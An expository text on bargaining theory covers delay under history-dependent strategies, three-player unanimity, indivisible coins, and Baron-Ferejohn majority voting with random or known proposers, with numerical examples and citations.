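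History-dependent play can also produce delay, which an analysis limited to Markov equilibria would miss. Suppose c is 10 cents, Ann opens by demanding the whole dollar, Bob refuses, and they agree on an even split in round two. After paying for the wasted round, each has 40 cents. If Ann opens with any other offer, they switch to the stationary equilibrium that is worst for her, where she can keep only 10 cents. If Bob proposes anything other than an even split in round two, they switch to the one that is worst for him, where he can keep only 10. Both therefore prefer to go through with the delay. With an even split, this works only if c is no more than a quarter of the dollar, since otherwise Ann would gain by settling for c at once. If the players agree on a larger share for Ann in round two, delay is possible for costs up to a third of the dollar, the limit that Binmore and colleagues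 give. They add that the delay need not become negligible when the rounds get very short.

### Making only the proposer pay

Impatience is one way to interpret δ. Binmore and colleagues describe another, in which the players do not mind waiting, but after each rejection the negotiations collapse with probability 1 − δ and both players get nothing. The equations for the shares are the same under both interpretations.

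*A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (2021) puts this risk on the proposer alone. After a rejection, the proposer drops out with probability 1 − δ, and the responder stays in. The paper's example is the formation of a Belgian government in 2019–2020. The Flemish nationalist party N-VA won the largest share of the vote and got the first chance to form a coalition, but the other parties rejected its programme and eventually governed without it.

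With two players, a responder who rejects is left alone with the dollar with probability 1 − δ and otherwise becomes the proposer. The responder's share r therefore satisfies r = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − r), which simplifies to r = 1 − δr. This is Rubinstein's equation with the roles exchanged. The responder gets 1/(1 + δ) and the proposer gets δ/(1 + δ), so at δ = 0.9 the proposer gets 2.6 cents less than an equal share.

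This result counts against Smith's idea that the proposer's advantage comes from being the only one who can make an offer. The proposer here is also briefly the only one who can make an offer, and still does worse than the responder. In these games the advantage goes to the player who would lose less if the offer were rejected.

This variant has more than one equilibrium, but they all give the same expected payoffs. A rejection never destroys the dollar, because somebody is always left to collect it. The players can therefore agree at once, agree after ten rounds or refuse every offer until one of them drops out, and their expected payoffs are the same in each case.

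### Three players who must all agree

Now add Carol. The three players take turns proposing in the order Ann, Bob, Carol, and a proposal passes only if both responders accept it. In a stationary equilibrium the proposer again gets some amount v. The next player in line can reject and become the proposer one round later, so he must get δv. The third has to wait two rounds for her turn and gets δ²v. The three shares add up to a dollar, so

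v = 1/(1 + δ + δ²).

At δ = 0.9, Ann gets 36.9 cents, Bob 33.2 and Carol 29.9. The proposer's advantage is 3.6 cents, and it vanishes as δ approaches 1. Ray also solves two other procedures in which everyone has the same discount factor. At δ = 0.9, Ann gets 35.7 cents if the first player to reject makes the next proposal, and 40 cents if each proposer is drawn at random.

Without the Markov restriction, any division is possible when δ is at least one-half. An unpublished example by Shaked proves this. Rausser and Simon (1992), in *A noncooperative model of collective decision making*, refer readers to accounts of it by Sutton and by Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*.

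Let δ be 0.9 and suppose Ann is proposing and the players are to agree on 5 cents for her, 5 for Bob and 90 for Carol. The players always share an expectation about the final division. Each proposer proposes that division, and each responder accepts any offer worth at least δ times his expected share. The expectation changes only if a proposer asks for more than her own expected share. In that case, before anyone responds, the players come to expect that a responder whom she has offered less than 50 cents will get the whole dollar.

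Suppose Ann tries the stationary division and offers Bob 33.2 cents and Carol 29.9. She has asked for more than 5 cents and offered Bob less than 50, so everyone now expects Bob to get the dollar. He rejects, because a dollar next round is worth 90 cents to him today. In round two he proposes to keep everything, and Ann and Carol accept. Ann gets nothing, so she does better by proposing the original division and taking her 5 cents.

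Ann and Carol accept zero in round two because, even if they refused, everyone would still expect Bob to get the dollar later and them to get zero. Carol could ask for 20 cents on her own turn, but the reward would then move to Ann or Bob, whichever of them she had offered less than half, and that player would reject. The threat of a new punishment makes everyone comply with the current one.

The condition on δ arises because there are two responders. If the proposer keeps anything for herself, at least one responder gets less than 50 cents and can be rewarded for rejecting. He gives up that amount today for a dollar next round, which is worthwhile if δ is at least one-half. In Ray's version, where the player who rejects proposes next, δ must be above 1/(n − 1) with n players. With eleven players, a discount factor just above 0.1 is enough, so even very impatient players could sustain any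 division.

With two players, Ray's condition would require δ above 1, which is impossible for anyone who dislikes waiting. Suppose Ann is meant to get nothing but asks for 5 cents. Bob is the only responder, so he would get the other 95. If he rejects, he gets at most a dollar next round, which is worth 90 cents to him now, so he accepts and the punishment fails.

Agreement may not be immediate with three players either. In *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement*, Carvalho (2015) constructs equilibria in which the players agree only after several rounds, and others in which they never agree.

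### Arguments for and against Markov play

In the three-player game, the Markov restriction reduces the possible divisions from all of them to one. Because the prediction comes almost entirely from this restriction, a theorist who adopts it needs a reason other than wanting a prediction.

As the number of rounds T grows, the division in the finite game approaches the stationary one. With three players and δ = 0.9, backward induction gives Ann 100 cents in a one-round game, 10 in two rounds, 10 in three and 82.9 in four, and her share settles at 36.9 cents in long games. A last round rules out Shaked's punishments, because the last proposer takes the whole dollar whatever happened earlier. Rausser and Simon use long finite games in their own model, partly because they think the endless version has "no predictive power". They also argue that approaching deadlines often push real negotiators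 to compromise.

The punishments also require all three players to change their expectations at the same moment without discussing it. If a proposer asks for one cent too much, the expected division changes from 5, 5 and 90 cents to a whole dollar for one person. Binmore and colleagues report that the stationary division is again the only result if expectations have to be continuous, so that a small change in an offer cannot cause a jump like this. Shaked's construction also needs players to accept zero when refusing would bring them zero. In the variant where rejected proposers may drop out, such a player refuses, because refusing gives her a small chance of a better position, worth 4.7 cents at δ = 0.9. The construction then fails, and the equilibrium payoffs are unique again for any number of players. Li lists several papers that instead restore a single outcome by letting players exit.

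Some theorists defend the assumption of stationary play because it is simple. Binmore and colleagues reply with Rubinstein's objection that it also stops players from learning from each other's past demands. They do not assume it for two players, and Rubinstein's theorem makes it unnecessary in that case.

This objection is stronger with three players, because ignoring the past changes the answer. Three colleagues who divide a bonus every year may well remember who asked for too much, and could hold each other to an unequal split. This shows that history can matter, but it gives no reason to expect the particular switches in Shaked's example, which three strangers would have no obvious way to settle on. The stationary division is therefore the more plausible prediction for strangers. For people with a shared past, the theory can't predict the division unless we know what they have come to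 expect of each other.

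## What an indifferent responder does, and dollars made of cents

In the equilibria of the alternating-offers game, the proposer offers the responder exactly his continuation value. At δ = 0.9 with no last round, Ann offers Bob 47.4 cents, and refusing is also worth 47.4 cents to him. He is indifferent, but when the dollar is perfectly divisible he accepts in every equilibrium, so his acceptance doesn't need to be assumed separately.

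### Why the indifferent responder accepts

The reason is the same as in the ultimatum game. If Bob refused an offer of zero in that game, Ann could always gain by reducing a positive offer, so she would have no best offer. Osborne shows this in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2004).

Refusing only some of the time leads to the same problem. If Bob accepted an offer of zero nine times out of ten, it would give Ann 90 cents on average. An offer of 1 cent would give her 99 cents and an offer of half a cent would give her 99.5, so again there would be no best offer.

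In longer games, the continuation value takes the place of zero. Bob accepts anything above 47.4 cents, so if he refused exactly 47.4, Ann would want to offer the smallest amount above it, and no such amount exists. She would not want to let him refuse either, because she would then get 47.4 cents a round later, worth 42.6 now, instead of the almost 52.6 she could get by agreeing.

The argument therefore works only if the proposer loses something when the responder refuses. Osborne also describes the impunity game, in which Bob loses what Ann offered him if he refuses, but Ann keeps her own share. Ann offers zero in this game whatever Bob's answer will be, so he may refuse it in equilibrium.

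A proposer may also lose nothing from a refusal when players value a dollar equally in every round (δ = 1). For this case, with a fixed number of rounds, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, find many equilibria, all of which give the last proposer the whole dollar. Suppose Ann proposes last and Bob offers her the whole dollar in the round before. She gets the dollar whether she accepts or waits a round, so she may do either, and Bob gets nothing in both cases. An indifferent responder must accept only in the last round.

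### What a refusal costs when acceptance is final

Under a closed rule, a small extra amount is enough to win over a responder who would reject an offer when indifferent, because he keeps the extra once he accepts. This may fail when an accepted proposal only becomes the default for the next round, because the proposer could then take the extra back.

If money comes in coins, the extra payment can't be smaller than one coin. Osborne and Rubinstein solve the ultimatum game for K identical, indivisible units and find two equilibria. In one, the responder accepts zero and the proposer keeps all K units. In the other, he refuses zero, so she gives him one unit and keeps K − 1. The earlier argument no longer rules out his refusal, because one unit is the smallest positive offer and so her best one.

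The proposer's share differs between the two equilibria by one cent when the players divide a dollar in cents, but by half the total when they divide two concert tickets. With the tickets, she keeps either both or one, so her advantage over an equal share is either one ticket or nothing.

### Ten coins and free waiting

Let the dollar consist of ten coins and let δ be 1, with Ann and Bob taking turns as before.

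If an indifferent responder accepts, the last proposer gets everything, just as with a perfectly divisible dollar and no discounting. Ann therefore keeps 10 coins with T = 1, none with T = 2 and 10 again with T = 3.

Now suppose that an indifferent responder refuses.

With T = 1, Ann has to offer one coin, and she keeps 9.

With T = 2, Bob would keep 9 in the second round and leave Ann 1. An offer of 9 in the first round only matches this, so he refuses it. Ann would have to give him all 10 to get his consent, but she gets 1 by waiting. So she makes an offer he refuses, and they settle in round two.

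With T = 3, Ann makes the first and last offers, so Bob expects 1 coin if he refuses her first offer. He accepts only 2 or more. That would leave Ann with 8, so she prefers to wait for the 9 she expects in round three. In round two, Bob makes the offer. Ann expects 9 if she refuses and would accept only 10, so Bob prefers to wait for his 1. They settle in round three.

| Rounds allowed (T) | Ann's coins if ties are accepted | Ann's coins if ties are refused | Round of agreement if ties are refused |
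|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 3 |

Tie-breaking, even if capricious, changes the division by at most one coin, but it can delay agreement until the last round. Before that round, the two players' continuation values always add up to ten coins, so a proposer who offers the responder's continuation value keeps what she would get by waiting. If she has to offer one coin more for the responder to accept, she prefers to wait. The division therefore depends only on how the last responder answers an offer of zero.

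The delay in this example disappears if the players are even slightly impatient. Let δ be 0.95, and let indifferent responders still refuse. In the two-round game, Bob's 9 coins next round are worth 8.55 now, so he is no longer indifferent when Ann offers him 9 in round one. He accepts, and she gets her one coin without waiting.

Bob gets 9 coins even though he is impatient. Waiting would reduce their value to him to 8.55 coins, but Ann can't offer a fraction of a coin, and he would refuse 8. The same rounding happens in every earlier round, so the last proposer gets 9 coins however many rounds the rules allow. With a perfectly divisible dollar, the first proposer would get about 51 cents in a long game.

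Delay can return if the responder's answer to a tie depends on earlier offers. Van Damme and colleagues describe such an equilibrium, which can be shown with ten coins, two rounds and δ = 0.95. Ann opens by demanding all ten coins. Bob refuses and then offers her one, because after that opening she would turn down zero. After any other opening she would accept zero in round two, so Bob would expect to get all ten coins then, worth 9.5 now, and would refuse an opening offer of nine. Ann can therefore get a coin only by making a demand that she knows Bob will refuse. A Markov equilibrium excludes this plan because Ann's answer in round two cannot depend on her opening offer.

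### A smallest coin and no last round

With no last round, a smallest coin can change the division completely. This is easiest to see when Ann makes every offer. Osborne and Rubinstein show that any division is then possible if δ = 1. For example, Ann might always offer Bob 40 cents while he refuses anything less. If δ is below 1 and the dollar is perfectly divisible, Ann gets everything, because she can undercut any positive offer that Bob expects from her. At δ = 0.995, the 40 cents he expects next round are worth 39.8 now, so he would accept 39.9.

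Now suppose the dollar can only be divided into whole cents. The next offer below 40 is 39, which is less than 39.8, so Bob refuses it. Ann can no longer gain by offering less than 40, so 60 cents for her and 40 for him is an equilibrium again, even though she makes every proposal and both players are impatient.

The same thing happens when the players take turns. Suppose again that both players always propose 80 cents for Ann and 20 for Bob, and each refuses a smaller share. At δ = 0.995, Bob's 20 cents next round are worth 19.9 now, so he refuses 19. Ann's 80 cents are worth 79.6, so she refuses 79. So neither player can gain by asking for an extra cent, and neither wants to ask for less.

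In general, a player with share x refuses to give up a coin of size g if

(1 − δ)·x < g.

The left side is what she loses from one round of delay. It is larger for the player with the larger share, so if the condition holds for someone who gets everything, it holds for every division. With a dollar divided into cents, δ must therefore be above 0.99, the figure that Binmore and colleagues give. Van Damme and colleagues prove that any efficient division (one that leaves no money unclaimed) can be an equilibrium if rounds are short enough. Muthoo (1991), in *A Note on Bargaining over a Finite Number of Feasible Agreements*, proves the same for any finite set of agreements, such as a short list of possible contracts.

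Van Damme and colleagues give the example of $50,000, a smallest coin of one cent, interest of 10 percent a year and rounds of one minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a minute's interest on the whole sum is

$50,000 × 0.10 / 525,600 = 0.95 cents.

Someone who expects all $50,000 next minute therefore refuses $49,999.99 now, and every division of the money into whole cents is an equilibrium. The largest sum for which this holds is about g/(1 − δ), which is $36.50 if a round takes a day, $876 if it takes an hour, a little over $52,500 if it takes a minute and more than $3 million if it takes a second.

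All these equilibria can be stationary, so the Markov restriction does not help to choose between them, although it did when three players had to agree. Proposing also brings no advantage in these equilibria, since each player gets the same share whether she proposes or responds. If the players expect 80–20 in Ann's favour, she gets 80 percent even when Bob goes first. If they expect an even split, the proposer gets exactly half. In Rubinstein's equilibrium for the $50,000 case, the proposer would get about a quarter of a cent more than half, which nobody could pay in whole cents.

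Van Damme and colleagues point out that risk aversion narrows the range of divisions these simple strategies can support. Suppose each player values an amount of money at its square root. Giving up one cent of a large sum then reduces its value by about half the proportion it would for a risk-neutral player, while a minute's delay still reduces it by the same proportion. The largest share for which a player would refuse to concede a cent falls to about $26,280. With $50,000 to divide, the strategies still support an even split, but not one that gives either player $30,000.

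If strategies can depend on the history of play, agreement can also come very late. For example, Ann and Bob might split the $50,000 evenly in round 60, an hour after they start. Until then, each proposer demands everything and the other refuses. If a proposer makes any other offer, the players switch to the stationary equilibrium in which that proposer gets nothing. The responder then expects the whole sum a minute later, so he refuses even $49,999.99. Van Damme and colleagues show that such threats can support agreement in any round, including agreements that leave part of the money unclaimed. A Markov equilibrium excludes these long delays too.

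### Smaller coins or shorter rounds

At a fixed discount factor, making the coin smaller brings back Rubinstein's division. Van Damme and colleagues prove this by adapting Shaked and Sutton's argument. Let M be the most that the first proposer can get in any equilibrium, m the least and A the whole sum. The responder's continuation value now has to be rounded up to a whole number of coins. Leaving aside exact ties,

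M = A − (δm rounded up), and m = A − (δM rounded up).

It follows that

M − (δM rounded up) = m − (δm rounded up).

Each side is the cost of one round's delay, rounded down to whole coins. Because these whole numbers are equal, the exact costs, (1 − δ)M and (1 − δ)m, differ by less than one coin. Hence

M − m < g/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9, this puts all equilibrium payoffs for the first proposer within 10 cents of each other if the coin is one cent, and within 1 cent if it is a tenth of a cent. Working through the rounding, and allowing either answer at exact ties, gives narrower ranges for a one-dollar sum:

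| Smallest coin | Least the first proposer gets | Most the first proposer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 50 cents | 55 cents |
| 0.1 cent | 52.2 cents | 53 cents |
| 0.01 cent | 52.60 cents | 52.66 cents |
| Perfectly divisible | 52.63 cents | 52.63 cents |

The order in which the coin's size and the rounds' length shrink therefore matters. The division approaches Rubinstein's if the coin shrinks while δ stays fixed, but every division becomes possible if the rounds get shorter while the coin stays fixed. When both are small, the result depends on whether one round of delay costs more or less than a coin.

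A last round, however distant, removes this freedom. In the $50,000 case with one-minute rounds and a deadline 30 years away, the last proposer would get about $26,200 if money were perfectly divisible. With whole cents, rounding preserves the last proposer's share in each of nearly 16 million rounds, so that player gets at least $49,999.99, minus at most a minute's interest. Van Damme and colleagues note that the finite game therefore approaches the endless one as T grows only if money is perfectly divisible.

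They conclude that Rubinstein's model is unbalanced because it includes a tiny loss from delay but leaves out the smallest coin, which may be just as important. Binmore and colleagues defend the model by arguing that players usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than discount factors. If the only cost of delay is interest, the criticism seems right, since people who ignore a cent in $50,000 would hardly notice a minute's interest on that sum.

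In practice, delay usually costs more than the lost interest. Someone who values her time at $30 an hour loses 50 cents a minute, far more than the smallest coin. But that is a fixed cost per round, which leads to Rubinstein's lopsided result for fixed costs rather than his nearly even split. People also tend to bargain in round numbers. If two people negotiate over $50,000 in steps of $100, their smallest coin is in effect $100, while a week's interest on the whole sum is about $96. So even if they exchange only one offer a week, impatience alone does not determine how they divide the money.

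## Majority voting with a randomly chosen proposer

When every responder has to agree, the proposer decides only how much to offer each of them. Under majority rule she also chooses which responders to win over, and several may be willing to accept the same minimum share. The closed-rule game of Baron and Ferejohn has n players, with n odd. In each round the proposer is drawn at random, and each player has probability 1/n of being chosen, regardless of earlier rounds. A proposal needs a majority that includes the proposer, so she needs (n − 1)/2 other votes. If T rounds pass without an agreement, everyone gets nothing. All players have the same discount factor, vote as if pivotal and accept when indifferent. They learn who proposes only when the round begins, which affects the result a good deal.

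### One round, two rounds and more

With T = 1, the proposer keeps the whole dollar, as in the ultimatum game.

With T = 2, each player has a 1/n chance of taking the dollar in the second round. That chance is worth δ/n in round one, so this is the price of a vote. The first proposer pays it to (n − 1)/2 players, gives the rest nothing and keeps

1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

With three players and δ = 0.9, the proposer buys one vote for 30 cents and keeps 70. With five players, she buys two votes at 18 cents each and keeps 64.

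With T = 3, the price of a vote in round one also depends on whose votes the next proposer would buy. Suppose that every proposer is even-handed and picks her partners at random. Before the second draw, all the players are then in the same position and the whole dollar will be divided among them, so each expects 1/n, and a vote in round one costs δ/n as before. The same argument works for any larger number of rounds. In the even-handed equilibrium, adding a second round lowers the first proposer's share from the whole dollar to 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n), and adding further rounds does not change it.

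If there is no last round, the answer is again the same. Squintani, in *Models of Elections*, derives it by letting v be what a player expects before the draw in a symmetric stationary equilibrium. She proposes with probability 1/n, and then pays δv for each of (n − 1)/2 votes. Otherwise she is a responder, and half the time somebody buys her vote:

v = (1/n)·(1 − δv(n − 1)/2) + ((n − 1)/n)·(δv/2).

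On average, a player pays as much when she proposes as she receives when she responds, so v = 1/n and a vote costs δ/n.

| Players | Votes to buy | Share, δ = 0.9 | Advantage, δ = 0.9 | Share, δ = 1 | Advantage, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 70.0 cents | 36.7 cents | 66.7 cents | 33.3 cents |
| 5 | 2 | 64.0 cents | 44.0 cents | 60.0 cents | 40.0 cents |
| 101 | 50 | 55.4 cents | 54.5 cents | 50.5 cents | 49.5 cents |

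The proposer's share falls as the group grows, but her advantage rises, because an equal share of the dollar shrinks faster. (Squintani describes the share itself as rising with n, which is the reverse of what the formula gives.)

Unlike the advantage in Rubinstein's game, this one does not vanish when the players become patient. It has two parts:

(n − 1)/(2n) + (1 − δ)(n − 1)/(2n).

The first part is what the proposer saves by giving nothing to half of the other players, each of whom would get 1/n in an equal division. The second comes from the impatience of the players she pays. With three players and δ = 0.9, the parts are 33.3 and 3.3 cents. If all three had to agree, the first part would disappear and a randomly chosen proposer would keep only 40 cents.

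A responder offered 30 cents gains nothing by refusing, even though the proposer keeps 70. If he refuses, he has one chance in three of proposing and keeping 70 cents, one in three of getting 30 and one in three of getting nothing. That averages 33.3 cents a round later, which is worth 30 cents now.

### Favourites among equally cheap partners

According to the class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016), the two-round equilibrium does not determine whose votes the first proposer buys. She is indifferent, and with T = 2 her choice does not affect her own share. With three or more rounds, however, players in earlier rounds anticipate whom later proposers will choose, so any favouritism changes the share a proposer must offer for a vote.

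Take Ann, Bob and Carol with T = 3 and δ = 1. Each expects a third of the dollar from round three, so in round two the proposer pays one partner 1/3 and keeps 2/3. Suppose that Ann and Bob would both pick Carol, and Carol would pick Ann. Having a favourite costs them nothing, because the two available votes have the same price. Before the draw in round two, the players' expected shares are:

- Ann: 1/3 × 2/3 for proposing, plus 1/3 × 1/3 when Carol proposes, which makes 3/9;
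- Bob: 1/3 × 2/3 for proposing and nothing otherwise, which makes 2/9;
- Carol: 1/3 × 2/3 for proposing, plus 2/3 × 1/3 when Ann or Bob proposes, which makes 4/9.

If Ann proposes first, she buys Bob's vote for 2/9 of the dollar and keeps 7/9 (77.8 cents, compared with 66.7 cents in the even-handed equilibrium). Carol would also keep 7/9 as first proposer. Bob would have to pay Ann 1/3, so he would keep 2/3.

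The Markov restriction does not exclude these strategies, because no choice of partner depends on earlier offers or votes. Players may also choose between partners with any probabilities, so Ann's share as first proposer can be anything from 61.1 to 77.8 cents. Her share is lowest when Bob and Carol would pick each other in round two and Ann would toss a coin between them, because she must then offer 7/18 of the dollar to win either vote.

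Favouritism can therefore hurt a particular first proposer, but it never hurts first proposers on average. Two of the three players can buy the cheapest vote, and the third, whose own vote is the cheapest, buys the next cheapest. The average cost of a vote is then at most a third of the dollar, and it equals a third only if all three votes cost the same. The even-handed share of two thirds is therefore the lowest average share for first proposers in any Markov equilibrium of this game. In the example with Carol as the favourite, the average first proposer keeps 74.1 cents.

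### When the choice of partner depends on earlier proposals

Norman (2002), in *Legislative bargaining and coalition formation*, proved that with three or more rounds the finite game has a continuum of equilibrium divisions. In some of them, more players receive money than a minimal winning coalition includes. If the players are patient enough and there are enough rounds, any division that gives everyone something can occur in equilibrium.

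Strategies that depend on earlier proposals widen the range, even with only three rounds. Suppose δ is still 1 and the players expect Ann to open with 60 cents for herself, 25 for Bob and 15 for Carol. If this proposal fails, Ann and Carol will pick each other in round two. Bob then expects only 22.2 cents from refusing, so he accepts 25.

If Ann opens with anything else, the responder she offered more to becomes the favourite of both other players in round two. Refusing is then worth 44.4 cents to that responder and at least 22.2 to the other. If Ann tries to keep more than 60 cents, one responder gets less than 40 and the other less than 20, so both refuse. Ann does best to keep 60 cents and pay Carol 15, although she does not need Carol's vote.

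The threat is credible because the round-two proposer loses nothing by carrying it out. Either vote costs her a third of the dollar, whatever Ann proposed earlier, so she can choose which player to reward and which to punish. A known last round ruled out Shaked's punishments when all three players had to agree. It doesn't rule out punishment here because, although the last proposer still takes everything, the proposer before her has a tie to break.

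A Markov equilibrium excludes the 60–25–15 division because continuation values cannot depend on what Ann proposes, so she pays only the cheaper responder. Agranov and colleagues show that equilibrium proposals in their three-player finite games always give the proposer at least half the dollar and leave at least one other player with nothing. The proposer gets at least half because two responders who share at most a dollar cannot both expect more than 50 cents.

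Baron and Ferejohn had similarly shown that, with no last round and at least five players, any division is possible if δ is above (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)). This threshold is 0.875 for five players and approaches one-half for very large groups. If a proposer departs from the expected division, a majority votes her proposal down and the next proposer gives her nothing. The class notes raise two objections to such plans. Members would need to know the full history of proposals, which is unrealistic if δ represents the chance of re-election and newcomers keep arriving. The threat of punishment is also weak when the member who would carry it out is indifferent about doing so.

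For three players, the formula would require δ above 1, so the theorem does not apply. Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski study this case in *Subgame perfect equilibria in majoritarian bargaining*, partly because laboratory groups often depart from the stationary offer of δ/3 and sometimes delay agreement.

### Why stationary play leaves no room for favourites

In a stationary equilibrium of the endless game, players choose their partners the same way in every round. Suppose again that Ann and Bob always pick Carol. Carol's expected share is then larger than Bob's, so her vote costs more than his. Ann would rather buy Bob's vote, so Carol cannot remain the favourite. In the three-round game, Carol can be the favourite in round two because every vote costs the same then. Her vote costs more only in round one, when Ann can choose someone else.

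Several patterns of choosing partners still satisfy stationarity, as long as they keep the players' continuation values in balance. *A Continuous-Time Model of Multilateral Bargaining* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) gives the example of three players with equal chances of proposing and equal continuation values. Each player may choose a partner by coin toss, or the first may always pick the second, the second the third and the third the first. In both cases all players are picked equally often, so their expected payoffs are the same.

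Eraslan (2002), in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model*, proved that stationary payoffs are unique whenever agreement needs less than unanimous consent, even if players differ in how likely they are to propose and how patient they are. Eraslan also found that if all players have the same discount factor, a player's payoff never falls when her chance of proposing rises. If all are equally likely to propose, her payoff never falls when she becomes more patient. Eraslan and McLennan, in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in coalitional bargaining*, study more general voting rules, under which the winning coalitions may depend on who proposes. However, stationary payoffs are not unique in every game with a random proposer. Ambrus and Lu mention a known counterexample in which different coalitions have different amounts to divide.

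If Ann proposes with probability 32 percent, Bob with 33 and Carol with 35, and δ is 1, each still expects a third of the dollar in the stationary equilibrium, and any proposer keeps two-thirds. Ann is picked as the partner more often, which offsets her lower chance of proposing. She is the partner in 36 percent of cases, Bob in 34 and Carol in 30.

Eraslan's theorem makes the stationary share a definite prediction for the endless game. It does not show that a long finite game gives nearly the same share, which a theorist needs to know before substituting one game for the other.

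### A unique answer that does not settle

Exact ties create the multiple equilibria in the finite game, and small differences between the players usually remove them. Norman found that if the players differ in their time preferences, the finite game has a unique equilibrium, apart from exceptional cases in which ties reappear. Ambrus and Lu explain that the same is true for almost all unequal chances of proposing. In these cases, no proposer is ever indifferent between two coalitions, so backward induction gives a single answer.

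But that answer need not approach the stationary one. With chances of 32, 33 and 35 percent and δ = 1, backward induction gives Ann these shares when she proposes first:

| Rounds allowed (T) | Whose vote Ann buys | Ann's share as first proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's | 100.0 cents |
| 2 | Bob's | 67.0 cents |
| 3 | Carol's | 76.2 cents |
| 4 | Bob's | 63.3 cents |
| 5 | Carol's | 73.5 cents |
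| 6 | Bob's | 62.9 cents |
| 7 | Carol's | 73.2 cents |
| 8 | Bob's | 75.8 cents |
| No last round, stationary | Either | 66.7 cents |

The movement comes from the same link between popularity and price. One round before the end, Ann's vote costs 32 cents, a little less than the others, so Bob and Carol would both buy it. This raises her expected share before that round to 43.2 cents, the highest of the three. Carol, whose vote nobody would buy, expects only 23.8 cents. Ann and Bob therefore want Carol's vote one round earlier, which makes her vote expensive in the round before that. A difference of a cent or two at the end is enough to start these changes.

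Norman concludes that neither the symmetric game nor the slightly unequal one helps in selecting an equilibrium of the endless game. This is a serious problem for justifying the stationary equilibrium as an approximation to a long game with a known number of rounds. In the symmetric game that justification needs an extra assumption of even-handedness, and with small differences between the players it can fail altogether. The stationary equilibrium can also be defended for its simplicity. Ambrus and Lu cite a result by David Baron and Ehud Kalai that it is the unique simplest equilibrium of the endless game, but this result does not connect it to a finite game.

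### Proposals at random times before a deadline

Ambrus and Lu (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Long Finite Horizons*, restore the connection by changing when players can propose. Their legislature has a fixed deadline but no numbered rounds. Each player gets chances to propose at random moments, at her own average rate, so nobody knows whether another chance will come. In their main version, the players receive their shares on a date that does not depend on when they agree, such as the start of a fiscal year, so delay hurts them only because the deadline may arrive before the next chance to propose.

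Ambrus and Lu prove that Markov payoffs in this game are unique and approach the stationary payoffs as the deadline recedes. The case of three equal players is easy to work out. Let m be the average number of opportunities to propose that remain. The chance that at least one more occurs is 1 − e^(−m), and the next proposer will reach an agreement. The players therefore expect a third of this amount each if the present proposal fails, and a proposer keeps

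1 − (1 − e^(−m))/3.

Just before the deadline, the proposer keeps the whole dollar. Her share is 78.9 cents when one more opportunity is expected, 71.2 with two, 68.3 with three and 66.9 with five. It falls gradually to 66.7 cents, whereas in the even-handed game with numbered rounds it fell to that level in a single step because a second round was certain to follow a rejection.

Favourites cannot change this result. All three players' expected shares are zero at the deadline. If, working back from there, Carol's share rose above the others', nobody would buy her vote and the difference would shrink. In Norman's games, players cannot respond to a change in the price of a vote until a whole round has passed. Ambrus and Lu obtain the randomly timed game as the limit of games with many short periods, most of which pass without a proposal. If each period has a 1 percent chance of producing a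 proposal, being everyone's favourite for that period adds at most about 0.2 cents to a player's expected share, compared with the 22 cents it added when every round had a proposal.

Strategies that depend on earlier proposals can also produce other divisions in this model. Ambrus and Lu exclude these equilibria because they are not limits of equilibria in nearby games with short periods and unique payoffs. This is a better reason to assume Markov play than convenience, but it relies on games with exact ties being exceptional.

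Doubling the rate at which every player gets to propose is equivalent to doubling the time before the deadline. More frequent opportunities to propose therefore bring the division closer to the stationary one, even if the deadline doesn't change. When Ann and Bob took turns before a fixed date, by contrast, faster proposals still left nearly everything to the last proposer.

If the players have unequal rates, the stationary approximation can be inaccurate unless the deadline is far away. Ambrus and Lu consider three players who receive 15, 25 and 60 percent of the opportunities to propose. Close to the deadline, their expected payoffs are roughly proportional to these rates. When the deadline is far away, the two weaker players each expect 2/7 of the dollar and the strongest expects 3/7. Any proposer then pays 2/7 for a vote and keeps 5/7, or 71.4 cents. In general, if K votes are needed,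 the K players with the lowest rates end up with equal expected payoffs. The strongest player in this example would choose an intermediate deadline, because the weaker players' votes become more expensive when there is more time.

A player who never gets to propose is an exception. With δ = 1 and no last round, a stationary equilibrium can give her 20 cents because every proposer pays her that much for her vote, expecting the next proposer to do the same. With a deadline, however distant, she gets nothing. The last proposer has no reason to pay her, so proposers in every earlier round can also get her vote for nothing.

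Ambrus and Lu's result makes the stationary share a reasonable approximation for a legislature that faces a distant deadline and cannot predict how many proposals it will have time for. In a game with exactly three announced rounds, however, the first proposer may keep 61 cents or 78 cents even in a Markov equilibrium, depending on whom the players expect the next proposer to favour.

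## Majority voting when the next proposer is known

When a random draw picks each proposer, every responder has some chance of making the next offer, so the current proposer must offer her a share of the dollar to win her vote. Suppose instead that the players learn one round ahead who will propose next, while majority rule and the closed rule stay the same. If failure to agree leaves everyone with nothing, the first proposer then keeps the whole dollar, however many rounds the game has.

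### Alice, Bob and Carol

Agranov and colleagues illustrate this with a three-round game in which Alice proposes first, Bob second and Carol third. Two votes pass a proposal, δ is 1, and each player receives a default payoff if all three proposals fail. Suppose the defaults are 20 cents for Alice, 30 for Bob and 10 for Carol, as in the earlier one-round example.

Round three is then the same as in that example: Carol pays Alice 20 cents, gives Bob nothing and keeps 80.

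In round two, Bob can buy Alice's vote for 20 cents or Carol's for 80. He pays Alice 20, gives Carol nothing and keeps 80.

In round one, Bob would refuse anything under 80 cents, but Carol expects nothing if the proposal fails. Alice therefore offers her nothing and keeps the whole dollar, and Carol votes yes. (If Carol refused zero, Alice could win her over with a tiny fraction of a cent.)

Carol can't demand anything for her vote in round one because she would do so well in round three. If she refused Alice's offer, Bob would propose next, and he would buy Alice's vote for 20 cents rather than Carol's for 80. Alice and Bob would then pass his proposal before Carol got her turn.

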